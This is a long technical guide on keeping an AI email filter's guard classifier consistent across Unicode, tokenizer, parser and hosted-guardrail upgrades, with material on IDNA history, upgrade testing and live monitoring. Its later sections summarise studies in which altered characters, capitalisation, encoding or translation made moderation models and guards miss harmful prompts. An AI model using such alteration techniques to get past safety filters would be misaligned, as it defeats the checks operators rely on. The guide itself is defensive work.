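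llama.cpp's converter has a useful way to detect an unfamiliar tokenizer. It runs a fixed string through the tokenizer and computes a hash of the resulting token IDs. The string includes emoji, runs of digits, repeated spaces, English contractions with odd capitalization, and text in Khmer, Chinese and Bulgarian. If the hash isn't on the converter's list, the conversion stops with an error. The project also keeps about 40 short strings with the tokens that Hugging Face's software gives for each, and its developers use them to test their own tokenizer.

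An operator can check whether an upgrade changes a guard's tokenization by saving the token IDs for a fixed set of texts beforehand, then tokenizing the texts again afterwards and looking at every difference. The saved IDs should come from the software versions the developer used to train the guard, if these are known. The texts should include quoted words, order numbers, HTML, a ligature and each language that customers use.

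A few short strings can easily miss a rare fault. According to the comment in llama.cpp's code, the hash will "(hopefully)" identify the splitting method. If a fault like Mistral's affected 1% of tokens at random, a sample of 100 tokens would have a 37% chance of missing it. With 1,000 tokens, the chance would fall to about 1 in 23,000. Faults aren't random, so the shop should test several hundred real emails instead of relying on that figure. Tokenizing them takes seconds and doesn't require running the guard.

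## Choosing whether to pin a version, follow upstream or convert input to one form

The shop can compare tokens to see what an upgrade would change, but it still has to decide whether to install it. It can pin the old version, follow upstream by installing each new version as it comes out, or convert all input to one agreed form at the start so that fewer programs interpret the original text. The engineers who brought non-English letters to domain names have worked with all three approaches since 2002, and their standards show the drawbacks of each over decades.

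### How each choice fails

Pinning keeps a filter the same while the text that customers send keeps changing. A rule that accepts only known characters will reject new ones if its tables are old, and customers will complain. But nobody complains when old tables cause a masking or blocking rule to let new characters through, so the shop could miss the rufiyaa sign without noticing.

A pin also keeps out security fixes, which developers often ship together with changes in behavior. For example, an operator who pinned Python so that html.parser would keep extracting the same text would also have kept the slow parser. Operators can avoid this problem with software that lets them pin only the data, as SentencePiece does with its normalization table.

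Following upstream brings in new characters and fixes, but it can change a filter's verdicts when nobody is checking them. UTS #46 is the Unicode Consortium's procedure for converting domain names. According to *Proposed Update UTS #46, Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing*, the edition for Unicode 16.0 ignores or replaces a number of characters that earlier editions disallowed, and accepts one of them as valid. This suggests that a link filter relying on the conversion to reject those characters would start accepting addresses that contain them after a routine data update. Browsers have to follow upstream for HTML because the HTML standard has no versions to pin.

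Conversion can destroy legitimate text. NFKC turns ½ into a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so an order for 3½ meters of carpet becomes one for 31⁄2 meters. It also turns the mathematical bold x into an ordinary x, which loses meaning where bold marks a vector, as it does in many textbooks. Deleting joiners misspells Persian words. These losses produce no error and the result often looks plausible, so the recipient can't repair the text later without the original.

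### Domain names fixed at Unicode 3.2

The domain name system finds the server behind a web address. In practice it works with the letters a to z, digits and hyphens, so a program converts straße.de to xn--strae-oqa.de before looking it up. If two programs convert the same name differently, they may reach different servers.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the first standard for this conversion, known as IDNA2003, in 2003. It built on a general procedure from *Preparation of Internationalized Strings ("stringprep")* (Hoffman and Blanchet, 2002). A program first replaces or deletes characters according to a table, then applies NFKC. It then rejects any result that contains a prohibited character, and finally checks any text that runs from right to left. The tables cover Unicode 3.2, and only a formal decision by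 the IETF could extend them.

The two engineers knew that Unicode would keep growing by about one version a year, so they planned for characters that the tables didn't include. They distinguished stored strings, such as registered domain names, from queries, such as a name typed into a browser. Queries may contain unassigned code points, but stored strings may not. If both could, a program might report a match between two strings that newer tables would treat as different. Because stored strings can't, an old program that looks up a name with a new character finds either the right name or nothing.

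Finding no match is safe in a domain lookup but may be unsafe in an AI filter. If a sender isn't on the shop's list of approved suppliers, a person looks at the email, but if a sender isn't on its list of blocked customers, the email goes through. The shop can still adopt half of the rule by keeping unassigned code points out of its own lists and noting when they appear in messages.

Hoffman and Blanchet also protected the conversion against the kind of failure that Spotify later had. They worked out which characters would change again if a program lowercased and normalized them a second time, and added entries to the table so that one run was enough. This guarantee held only if the program used normalization data from the same Unicode version as the table. Spotify probably lost it when a Python upgrade brought in newer data.

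Pinning the Unicode version let every program with the same tables get the same result, but it also meant that nobody could register a name containing a character added after 2002. The procedure also deleted joiners and non-joiners, because these weren't supposed to make two identifiers different, so Persian names lost part of their spelling.

The pin has also long outlasted the standard. The replacement, IDNA2008, was complete in 2010. A survey in *Transparent Handling of Internationalized Domain Names in Name Resolution APIs* (Rodenhaeuser, 2026) found that Python's built-in converter and Java's `java.net.IDN` class still followed IDNA2003. Changing them could break programs that depend on the old results, and that risk doesn't shrink with time, so a pin without an end date can easily become permanent.

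### Following Unicode, and the warning about version 7.0

IDNA2008 replaced the fixed table with rules. A program uses a character's Unicode properties to calculate whether the character is allowed in domain names, disallowed, or allowed only in certain contexts. The rules work with any Unicode version from about 5.0 onward, so people can use new scripts without waiting for the IETF to write new tables. The rules also allow the non-joiner again, between letters that would otherwise join or after the sign that removes a vowel in Indian scripts.

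But a character's status could now change whenever the Unicode Consortium corrected its properties. The IETF therefore planned to have an expert review each new version and propose exceptions for changes that would cause problems. Unicode 6.0 made two disallowed characters valid and one valid character disallowed. The IETF accepted all three changes without adding exceptions.

Unicode 7.0 added an Arabic letter, beh with a small mark called a hamza above it. People could already produce the same shape by typing an ordinary beh followed by a combining hamza. Normalization makes the two ways of writing ä identical, but it leaves the two forms of beh different because the Unicode Consortium considers them linguistically different. Two domain names could therefore look identical, even in large type, and lead to different servers. A check for mixed scripts wouldn't catch this, since both names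 are entirely Arabic.

In a January 2015 warning, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises the IETF, recommended leaving every letter with a hamza above it out of new identifiers when software can't tell which language the user is writing (IAB, 2015). It also advised against updating the official reference tables for domain names to Unicode 7.0 until the IETF had a solution.

Roozbeh Pournader, who now edits Unicode's security standard, objected that the list included some very common letters. In a message quoted in *Fwd* (Sullivan, 2015), he wrote that one of them, yeh with a hamza, was perhaps among the ten most frequent in the Arabic script. His objection was strong, because blocking that letter would have burdened far more people than the new character was likely to confuse. In February the IAB revised its statement to concentrate on asking the IETF for a solution, according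 to Fältström in *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 12.0.0*.

The IETF never agreed on a solution. Its discussions showed that the problem was older than Unicode 7.0 and wasn't limited to Arabic. For example, the Scandinavian letter ø looks like an o with a combining stroke, but normalization doesn't convert one to the other. The reference tables stayed at Unicode 6.0 while software adopted newer versions. In March 2018, with Unicode 10 in common use, the IAB (2018) concluded that the freeze "does ongoing damage" without bringing a solution any closer, and asked for updated tables by June.

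The freeze pinned published tables that nobody had to use. IDNA2008 requires software to calculate each character's status from whatever Unicode version it has, and the tables are only a convenience. But many people remembered that the tables in IDNA2003 were binding. Some concluded that IDNA2008 didn't work with anything newer than Unicode 6.0, as Klensin and Fältström report in *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications (IDNA) Review for New Unicode Versions*. The freeze thus held back people who trusted the tables, without protecting anyone whose software ignored them.

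### The reviews that fell behind

RFC 8753, which Klensin and Fältström wrote and the IETF published in April 2020, sets out a review for every major Unicode version. First, a program calculates the status of every code point under the old and new versions and lists the differences. Then a team of experts examines the new characters for problems like the one with the hamza. If they can't settle a case quickly, the character is listed as "under review" in the tables, and everyone should treat it as unsafe until the experts decide.

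Before RFC 8753, reviewers had always accepted Unicode's changes, even though the IETF had promised that valid names would stay valid. Now a character keeps its old status unless there is very strong evidence that keeping it would cause significant harm.

An operator is most likely to skip the second part of the review. When Fältström compared Unicode 6.0 with 7.0, he found no change that affected the calculated status of an existing character. An automatic comparison would therefore have detected no problem with the version that caused the warning. Similarly, the shop's token comparison tests only texts the shop already has, so it can't detect a problem with a character that none of them contains.

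The reviews didn't keep pace with Unicode releases. Work on Unicode 11 was still unfinished when Unicode 12 came out, according to IETF's *Protocol Action*, so the next review covered both. In *Last Call*, the reviewer Levine urged the IETF in October 2021 to publish that review quickly and start on versions 13 and 14. The review came out in March 2022, three years after Unicode 12.0. The French network engineer Bortzmeyer (2022), in *RFC 9233 : IDNA2008 and Unicode 12.0.0*, called the process a muddle and said this was a euphemism.

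Later attempts got no further than drafts. The IETF's *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 15.0.0* expired before publication. *Internationalized Domain Names for Applications 2008 (IDNA2008) and Unicode 17.0.0* (Fältström, 2025) tried to cover everything since version 12.0 and marked some characters "under review". Fältström posted it in March 2025, and it expired that September, eight days after Unicode 17.0 came out. By August 2026 he had posted no revision.

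The delays appear to have done little harm. Unicode assigned 28,544 code points between versions 6.0 and 12.0, and only one character changed status after its introduction. Few people other than specialists use that character, a mark from Sharada, an old script of Kashmir. It went from disallowed to valid, so older software may still reject names that contain it. The IETF again decided against an exception, partly because every program would have needed an update to apply it.

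But this count covers only what a program can compare. Nobody has a similar figure for new characters that look the same as an existing sequence, and Fältström writes that the underlying problem is still not fully understood. Programs that claim to follow IDNA also differ in the basic rules they apply. He lists five approaches in use, including IDNA2003 itself, homemade updates of it and two mixtures of the old and new standards.

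The two parts of the review progressed at different speeds because only one of them can be automated. The IETF's page on its relations with Unicode describes a tool that downloads the data for each version and generates the tables. People who know the scripts must judge new characters, and RFC 8753 warns that no single expert is likely to know enough. Yet Fältström wrote the published review and the draft for 17.0, maintains the tool and serves as the IETF's contact with the Unicode Consortium. The process depends so heavily on him that it will stop whenever he is busy.

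A shop with one filter engineer is in the same position. It can't hire experts in every script, but it can review characters when they first appear. If an email contains a character missing from the filter's tables, the filter holds the email for an employee to review. Once the employee has added the rufiyaa sign, for example, to the money-masking rule and the list of known characters, later emails with the sign go through as usual. The shop never has to study most of the 13,007 characters in Unicode 18.0, because no customer will send them.

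### Converting once and sharing the result

Canonicalization means converting input once to a single form that every later step uses. Rodenhaeuser proposes this for domain names. Programs with tables older than Unicode 15.1 convert "STRAẞE.de", written with a capital ß, to strasse.de, while programs with newer tables convert it to the encoded form of straße.de. These are separate domains and may have different owners. If the shop's link filter has the old tables and the employee's computer has the new ones, the filter approves one site and the browser opens the other.

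Even within Microsoft's software, a Windows conversion function turns ß into "ss" while recent versions of .NET keep it. Under the proposal, only the resolver, the program that looks up a name, would convert that name, using tables from Unicode 15.1 or later. It would then make the converted name available to other programs, so that a filter could check exactly what the resolver looks up. The proposal is an individual draft that has no official standing in the IETF and expires in January 2027, but the IAB recommended the same division of work in 2011.

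For an email, the shop's converter would work in this order:

1. Decode the bytes into characters.
2. Parse any HTML and extract the text, which also decodes HTML character codes.
3. Replace or delete misplaced invisible characters.
4. Apply NFC.
5. Save the result alongside the original email.

The guard classifier and the main model then both receive the saved result, and no later step decodes or cleans the text again. The checks run after the conversion, as Hoffman and Blanchet advised in 2002.

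NFC is the better choice for the shared text because it keeps 3½ and 5² intact. But it also keeps the "ﬁ" ligature, which the shop's keyword rule can't match. To fix this, the shop can apply NFKC and case folding to a copy of the text, search that copy for keywords, and then discard it.

This works for a rule that holds the whole email, such as the one for "confidential". It works less well for the money-masking rule, which has to edit the text. A ligature becomes two letters in the second copy, so everything after it shifts by one place, and the filter could mask the wrong characters in the shared text. Rules that edit should therefore run on the shared text before the guard and the model receive it.

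The guard's tokenizer may normalize the text again, as in the order for 10² tiles. Replacing that normalization could make the guard less accurate, so the shop has to accept the mismatch or choose a guard whose tokenizer doesn't change the text.

### Whether conversion only moves the dependency

Converting input to one form reduces the number of places where a shop has to choose between pinning a version and following upstream. The shop must still make that choice for the converter, which has its own parser and Unicode tables.

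Normalizing the email in one place still reduces mismatches. When four programs each normalize it, any of the six pairs could disagree, and any upgrade can create a new mismatch. Having one program do it for all of them removes those disagreements and leaves the shop with one set of tables to test and one version to restore if an upgrade goes wrong.

It is often less dangerous for components to make the same mistake when converting text than to convert it differently. Greek has two lowercase forms of sigma, one used only at the ends of words, but a single capital. A domain name that ends in sigma therefore converts differently depending on whether someone types it in capitals. Rodenhaeuser admits that the proposal can't fix this and guarantees only that "every component disagrees in the same way". That consistency is most of what a filter needs, because even if the converter garbles an email,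 the guard checks the same garbled text that the model will act on.

The skeptic has a stronger case about faults in the converter itself. If an upgrade makes it drop part of a message, the guard, the keyword rule and the model all lose that part, and no other program in the system can detect the loss. Saving the original emails helps, because the shop can run old ones through the new converter and look for differences.

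Old tables could also cause the guard and the model to receive different text, because a later program with newer data might rewrite a character that the converter left unchanged. Holding emails with unrecognized characters prevents most of these mismatches. The converter also can't control what happens inside a hosted model or a customer's email program.

### What a supplier's version number covers

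With a hosted filter, the operator can't see the text processing and has to rely on the supplier's version numbers. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, an operator edits a working draft of a guardrail and saves numbered versions, which AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes as snapshots. The application calls a saved version, so editing the draft doesn't change the live filter.

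AWS's *CreateGuardrailVersion* tells operators to create a snapshot when they are satisfied with a configuration. The snapshot saves the operator's own choices, such as which topics to deny, but doesn't by itself guarantee that AWS will keep using the same classifier, tokenizer or normalization. Unless AWS commits to that in writing, operators should record the settings as pinned and the text processing as unknown.

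OpenAI has offered moderation models under dated names and under a name ending in "latest". Using a dated name is closer to pinning, while using "latest" means following upstream, usually without a review by the operator. Microsoft can tune its content filter without changing the API version, according to the moderator who answered Donoher's question. An API version mainly fixes the format of requests and replies, so an operator can infer little from it about verdicts.

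Before relying on any of these version numbers, an operator should ask the supplier whether it covers the model, the tokenizer and any text cleaning, or only the settings. The operator also needs to know how much notice the supplier gives before retiring a version, because a pin on a hosted service works only while the supplier keeps that version running.

### A decision for each component

The table below applies these choices to the shop. The shop generally pins the parts that a guard was trained with. It follows upstream for programs that parse text from strangers, because fixing known security flaws in them is more urgent than avoiding possible changes in verdicts. An engineer may install a security fix before the usual approval, but should still run the token and text comparisons, which take little time.

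Every pin has an end date. After that date, the live filter keeps running, but the shop's release process blocks further updates to the system until the filter's owner upgrades the component or sets a new date and records the reason. Someone who wants the upgrade for another reason, such as a new feature, shouldn't be the only person to approve it. The periods are suggestions for a small company, and a bank would probably choose shorter ones.

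| Component | Choice | Who approves a change | When the pin expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converter and its Unicode tables | Pin, and hold emails with unrecognized characters | Filter's owner, after readers of the affected languages check samples | Three months after each Unicode release |
| Unicode data in rules that mask or block | Follow, adding new characters by hand until the package has them | Filter's owner | No pin |
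| Unicode data in rules that accept only certain characters | Pin | Filter's owner | After one year |
| Lookalike table and stored skeletons | Pin together, and recompute the skeletons at each upgrade | Filter's owner | Same date as the converter |
| HTML parser and sanitizer | Follow | Engineer on duty for security fixes, filter's owner for other releases | One week after a security fix, if an upgrade has to wait |
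| Markdown parsers in the filter and the display | Pin a pair that finds the same links | Filter's owner and the display's developer | One week after a security fix, otherwise after three months |
| Employees' browsers | Follow | Nobody, because they update themselves | No pin |
| Guard classifier, tokenizer files and library | Pin as one unit | Filter's owner, after comparing tokens and verdicts | When the library stops receiving security fixes, or after six months |
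| Hosted guardrail | Pin the numbered version, and record the text processing as unknown | Filter's owner | After six months, or earlier if the supplier retires it |
| Hosted main model | Pin a dated version if the supplier offers one | Product manager and filter's owner | One month before the supplier retires it |

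## Testing a defense before an upgrade

The owner of the shop's filter approves most upgrades only after comparing the old version with the new one. The comparison has to cover which attacks each version catches as well as how many, because the new version can catch almost as many as the old one while catching different ones.

### Running both versions on the same messages

The operator runs the same test messages through two copies of the defense. One copy uses the versions in the live system's inventory, and the other differs only in the component due for an upgrade. Both use the same rules, guard model files and threshold. If several components have to change together, the operator tests the whole upgrade first. If any verdicts change, swapping the components one at a time will usually show which one is responsible.

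Running the old copy twice before testing the new one is worthwhile because it shows the operator how many verdicts change without an upgrade. A keyword rule always gives the same answer to the same message, but a hosted model may not. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese-language moderation, reduced this problem by setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

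Thresholds can also distort a comparison. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, describes an apparent lead over a rival that disappeared once the researchers tuned both systems' thresholds on the same data. The shop should first compare its two copies at the present threshold, because that is what customers would experience on the day of the upgrade. If the scores have shifted, it can choose a new threshold for the new copy and compare again.

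For each message, both copies save the decoded characters, the extracted text, the normalized text, the tokens, the guard's score and the verdict. The upgrade took effect at the first step where the two records differ. Suppose the new copy leaves the "fi" ligature in an invoice marked "confidential", but the shop still holds the email because the same word appears elsewhere in ordinary letters. The verdict is unchanged, so comparing only verdicts would miss the fault, and the next invoice might get through.

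Saving the text also makes rare effects easier to find. If an upgrade changes only the steps before the guard, the guard should give the same score to any email whose tokens stay the same. The shop can therefore run its whole archive through those early steps, which take little compute, and run the guard only on emails whose tokens change. An upgrade that alters one email in 200 would affect about ten in a random sample of 2,000, but about 500 in an archive of 100,000. This shortcut fails if the upgrade includes the library that runs the guard, because a change such as the new default precision in version 5 of transformers can alter scores even when the tokens match.

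Someone then reads every message whose verdict changed, because the totals don't show whether a new block is a false alarm or an attack that the old version missed.

### What public test suites leave out

Standards bodies and developers publish tests that show whether a program follows a standard. For normalization, Unicode supplies a file named NormalizationTest.txt with each version. A comment in the source code of the programming language Go explains its format. Each line has five columns: a string, followed by its NFC, NFD, NFKC and NFKD forms. (NFKD makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves characters split into their parts.) If c1, c2 and c3 are the first three columns, a correct program must satisfy

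`c2 = NFC(c1) = NFC(c2) = NFC(c3)`

One check in Unicode's normalization test file confirms that normalizing text a second time changes nothing. Spotify's repair made the same check on usernames. The test code of seshat, a Unicode library, quotes another rule, that normalization must not change any assigned character the file doesn't list individually.

Two normalizers can each pass the test file for their own Unicode version and still normalize newer characters differently. The file also doesn't test whether a filter calls the normalizer at all, so a perfect result would not have exposed the tables missing from version 5 of transformers.

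The official file has gaps even as a test of normalization. Debian's *normconf.cpp*, a copy of ICU's test program, adds two cases from 2001 that the Unicode file lacked. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) also lists Unicode's tests for right-to-left text and for the boundaries of words, sentences, lines and visible characters. None of these tests checks whether a program recognizes lookalike characters.

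For HTML, many parsers share a collection of tests from the html5lib project. html5rw's *HTML5 Parser Test Suite* reports that this parser passes all 8,888 of them, which cover encoding detection, tokenization and tree construction. One test contains a link and a paragraph that overlap:

`<a><p></a></p>`

The expected tree has an empty link before the paragraph and a second link inside it. A parser that passes this test has repaired the markup as the standard requires. But the filter may still extract the wrong text from a correct tree, for example by skipping image descriptions that the model receives.

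Test collections also have versions, and Mozilla notes that browser developers now edit the tree-construction files directly in their own test directory, so copies elsewhere can fall behind. The copy of html5lib's *Tree Construction Tests* in Go's repository includes a file for the `search` element. A parser could pass every test in a copy without that file and still mishandle the element. The browsers' version also supplies the same markup in different ways, including one character at a time, which could reveal faults in a parser that works correctly only when it receives the whole page at once.

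CommonMark's specification includes more than 500 examples that serve as tests, each pairing Markdown with the expected HTML, according to the project's GitHub page. cmark's *spec_tests.py* normalizes the HTML before comparing it, so outputs with minor differences can both pass. Version 0.30 of the specification added a note that not every feature of the HTML in the examples is binding. That is sensible for a Markdown test, but a filter that searches the HTML with a regular expression may depend on a minor or non-binding detail.

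Some projects run only part of a test suite. DokuWiki's developers test their wiki program with GitHub's Markdown examples but skip those they consider out of scope, according to *GfmSpecTest.php*. The skipped examples include difficult cases of asterisks next to other characters, where CommonMark 0.31 changed the rule about symbols. DokuWiki's *GFM Spec Test Fixture* also shows that the examples are still those for version 0.29. An operator who reads that a parser "passes the tests" should therefore check which version it passed and which examples the developers skipped.

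These conformance suites contain no attacks or filter verdicts, and an upgrade can improve conformance while weakening a filter. Python's html.parser, for example, became more correct when it began discarding unfinished tags, but this also removed any keywords inside them from the extracted text.

### Choosing the test messages

The test messages should include characters that the upgrade affects. The Unicode Consortium advises developers to check the properties of new characters and any changed properties of existing ones. For version 18.0, suitable messages include prices with the new currency signs, words containing soft hyphens, and Bengali and Balinese text, where some boundaries between visible characters have moved.

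The Consortium's beta notes also describe Chinese characters that Unicode has split, giving a new code point to a form that used to share one. A keyword with the old code point won't match a word typed with the new one. The shop should include both spellings of any keyword that contains such a character. It should take the list of split characters from the final files, not the beta notes.

Each character needs to appear in a sentence that one of the filter's rules might act on. A rufiyaa sign by itself tests only the Unicode table, while a refund request with the sign before an amount also tests the masking rule.

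The second source of messages is the filter's record of what it has blocked. A person should confirm that each message was an attack and remove customers' details. The shop should also add every attack that the filter once missed and now catches, since an upgrade could undo the fix.

Public collections of attacks can supplement these records, but the guard's developer may have trained it on them. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 examples from one Polish benchmark in their training data, so they excluded the benchmark. A guard may still recognize a memorized example after an upgrade changes its tokens, so testing with such examples could make the upgrade look safer than it is.

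Ordinary messages are as important in a test as attacks. In one of the collections that Górski and colleagues used, 97% of the prompts concerned crime, so a classifier that simply labeled every prompt as crime would have scored 0.910 out of 1 on their main measure. When they chose thresholds using that collection, the classifier they tested flagged every safe text as crime, which a test containing only attacks would have missed.

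The ordinary messages should come from the shop's own customers where possible and, as in the token comparison, include every language they use. The shop should count false alarms separately for each language, because a large English sample would hide a high rate in another language in the overall average. If 300 harmless Persian emails produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. With only 30 emails, it could be as high as about 10%.

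### How totals can hide lost catches

Suppose the shop runs 2,000 attack examples through both versions. The old one catches 1,900 and the new one 1,890, so the catch rate falls from 95.0% to 94.5%. Matching the verdicts message by message gives more detail:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 1,875 | **25** | 1,900 |
| Old version misses | **15** | 85 | 100 |
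| Total | 1,890 | 110 | 2,000 |

The upgrade lost 25 catches and gained 15. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only these 40 messages, because the other 1,960 got the same verdict from both versions. It divides the square of the difference by the number of changed verdicts:

(25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 100 / 40 = 2.5

If losses and gains were equally likely, a difference of at least ten would occur about 11% of the time (a p-value of about 0.11). By the usual 5% standard, the test doesn't show that the new version catches fewer attacks overall. An exact calculation, which is preferable when few verdicts change, gives a p-value of about 0.15 and the same conclusion.

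The 25 lost catches still need inspection. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same message, the upgrade caused each loss, and the same messages will get through again. The p-value helps judge whether the new version would do worse on other attacks like those in the test. An attacker who finds one message that gets through can send it repeatedly, so 15 gains elsewhere don't cancel out the damage.

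The losses may also have something in common. Suppose 12 of them are in Thaana, the Maldivian script, and none of the gains are. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of all 12 changes going in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 0.0005. This figure overstates the evidence if someone noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, because any group of messages might have stood out by chance. The shop can check by testing new Thaana examples. It may be able to tell sooner from the saved text, for instance if all 12 messages first differ at the normalization step.

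McNemar's test assumes that the messages are independent. If the 25 losses are slightly different copies of one message, the shop has found one fault, but the test counts it 25 times. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with 176,916 comparisons made from only 980 original messages. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the original messages, keeping all the comparisons from each message together.

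The shop should make the same paired table for its ordinary messages, where each newly blocked message counts as a false alarm. If it can't explain the lost catches or new false alarms, it can keep the old version while someone investigates, unless the upgrade fixes an urgent security flaw.

### How guards respond to altered characters

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how well moderation models and guards handle altered text. They changed the messages but kept the software the same, so the results show sensitivity to characters and don't show the effect of revising a standard.

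Wang and colleagues tested how well 12 general-purpose language models moderate Chinese text when characters are altered. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99.13% of them correctly. But the alterations increased the models' miss rate for harmful messages by 6.1 percentage points and their false alarm rate by 4.7 points.

Their overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, but they got 24.3% of the decisions they had made correctly on the original text wrong after it changed. If they were right about 65% of the time at first, as they were in a smaller part of the study, then about 16 decisions in every 100 went from right to wrong and about 11 went from wrong to right. Most of these changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy, as in the shop's example.

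Changing the words that made a message harmful did more damage than changing the words around them. Warning the models to expect altered characters only raised the share of correct decisions they kept by 1.0 to 1.5 points. People also disagreed about many of the labels. Before reviewers settled the differences, agreement between two annotators was 0.333, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This makes the accuracy figures less certain, but a model that changes its decision on the same message is inconsistent whichever label is right.

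Górski and colleagues' test is closer to the shop's situation because it used a dedicated classifier and evaluated a defense. They altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways, which changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions on average. Cleaning the text first reduced this to 3.0%. They call the test a "partly closed loop" because the cleaning step reversed their own alterations, and the classifier had seen three of the six kinds in training. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test couldn't measure whether cleaning would cause false alarms on ordinary messages.

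Even changing capitalization can make a guard flag harmless requests. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports false alarms on 1.6% of harmless requests in their original form, 17.3% in capitals and 19.3% in randomly mixed case, even though the guard's training data included 6,163 mixed-case examples.

The altered requests are better compared with each other than with the originals, because the share of harmful requests differs. The published rates imply that 7% to 8% of the original requests were harmful, compared with about 43% of the altered ones. This difference could explain why the guard's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, rose from 0.889 on the originals to 0.955 in lowercase even though both error rates were higher. Between the altered sets, false alarms rose from 3.3% in lowercase to 17.3% in capitals, a large effect for a change that leaves every word readable.

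*DecipherGuard* (2025) tested larger changes, in which the whole prompt was encoded or translated. Its defense blocked 74 to 98 percentage points more of these prompts than OpenAI's moderation model did. One simple filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, blocked 15.86% of unsafe prompts in their original form and 28.67% after they were altered. Because such a filter flags unusual text, it could also block harmless messages in languages that are rare in the model's training data.

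These percentages don't predict how a Unicode or parser upgrade would affect the shop's guard, because the researchers altered every message they tested, often heavily, while an upgrade may change only one character in a few emails. The shop can measure what share of the emails in its own archive the upgrade changes, then run the guard on those emails.

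## Watching a live defense for changes made elsewhere

The shop can test an upgrade only if it knows about it. Employees' browsers update themselves, an operating system update can replace a library, and a supplier can retrain a hosted filter without telling anyone. To notice such changes, the shop has to monitor the defense while it runs. It can do this in four ways:

| Monitoring | What it can detect | What it misses |
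|---|---|---|
| Watching upstream releases | Planned changes, often months ahead | Unannounced changes, and the effect on the shop's own filter |
| Logging component versions with every verdict | An unexpected upgrade, or two servers with different versions | Changes inside a hosted service |
| Replaying a canary set | A changed verdict on a known message, whatever the cause | Changes that affect none of the messages in the set |
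| Tracking block rates by language and format | A large shift in live traffic | Small losses, and the reason for any shift |

### Watching releases

On 28 January 2026, a bot that checks for new software releases for the Linux distribution Fedora reported that the latest version of Unicode was 18.0.0. Fedora had 17.0.0, according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *unicode-ucd-18.0.0 is available* (2026). Unicode 18.0.0 was still more than seven months from release. Its first public drafts weren't due until February, according to the timetable the Unicode Consortium (2025) had published in December. The ticket contains no explanation for the mistake.

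The false signal did little harm because the bot only opened a ticket for a person to read. A script that downloaded new tables on the same signal might have installed unfinished data. The shop should check a bot's report against the Unicode Consortium's announcement before acting. OpenJDK's developers worked from the official schedule instead. Sato's *Update Unicode Data Files to 18.0.0* gave the planned date as 15 September, one day before the actual release.

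The committee's decisions give much earlier notice. In November 2026, the Unicode Consortium (2026) published a task list that includes changes for Unicode 19.0. One affects word boundaries around the wide comma used in Chinese and Japanese text. A number containing this comma is one word under the current rules, but the new rules will split it, so a filter that looks for whole numbers may match only part of an order total. Another relaxes the requirement for the part of an email address before the @ sign from NFKC to NFC, so an address check that follows the standard will accept some addresses it now rejects. If Unicode keeps to its usual schedule, the shop has until about September 2027 to test both.

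### Turning a recorded version into an alarm

The database PostgreSQL already warns users about one kind of upstream change. It keeps text in sorted indexes so that it can find an entry without reading the whole table. The sorting rules, called a collation, may come from the ICU library or the operating system. If an update changes the order, PostgreSQL may search the wrong part of the index and miss an entry that is in the table. PostgreSQL's *ALTER COLLATION* explains that the database records a collation's version when someone creates the collation. Whenever PostgreSQL uses the collation, it compares that version with the current one and prints a warning if they differ.

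Broadcom's support article *WARNING* describes the warning appearing after an upgrade of Red Hat's version of Linux, when the recorded version was 2.17 and the system provided 2.28. Rihad's *Collation again here* reports a case in which the main server gave no warning but its replica did. The replica's operating system had version 34.0 of the rules instead of the expected 43.0. Checking only the main server would have missed this mismatch.

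PostgreSQL's warning has weaknesses too. For some collations it checks the version of the operating system's C library, which can change when the sorting rules don't. The blog post *the doom that came to postgresql when collations change* cautions about these false positives and notes that the warning may appear only in the log. *BUG #17923* reports it appearing there every 30 seconds after an upgrade. Even when the warning is this frequent, the operator has to rebuild the indexes before silencing it with the command that updates the recorded version. That command only makes the warning disappear, as Albe (2025) pointed out in a mailing-list reply, *Re: COLLATION update in 13.1*.

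The shop can use the same design for its list of blocked senders. It stores the Unicode version beside the skeletons and compares it with the filter's version at startup. If they differ, the shop recomputes the skeletons before it updates the stored version. The alarm should go to a person once per change.

The shop can save space by storing its version table once and logging only a hash of the table with each verdict. These records are especially useful during a partial upgrade. If emails go to two servers at random, both receive similar mail. When only one server has the new version, a lasting difference in their block rates probably comes from the upgrade.

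### Replaying a canary set

A canary set should contain messages that depend on different components. The shop could include an invoice with the "fi" ligature, a refund in rufiyaa, and the courier's table with the misplaced word "Cancelled:". It could send these through the live defense every hour and compare the output with saved results.

Keyword rules and parsers are deterministic, so the same software gives the same result for the same input. One changed verdict therefore proves that something changed, and the shop doesn't need statistics. The change may still be an improvement. If every verdict stays the same, the shop has learned little about messages unlike those in the set.

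The canary messages for a guard classifier should include several that score close to the threshold, on both sides. If the threshold is 0.50, a message that scores 0.51 may lose its label after a tiny shift in scores, while one that scores 0.99 will keep its label through a large shift.

Estimating how many attacks the guard catches is a different task, and a few dozen fixed messages can't do it. The shop needs fresh examples that nobody has used to train or adjust the filter. For a fall from a known catch rate p₀ to a lower rate p₁, the approximate number is

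n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. A value of 1.645 for z_α allows a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the rate hasn't fallen. A value of 0.842 for z_β gives an 80% chance, called the power, of noticing when it has. For a fall from 95% to 90%:

n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 149

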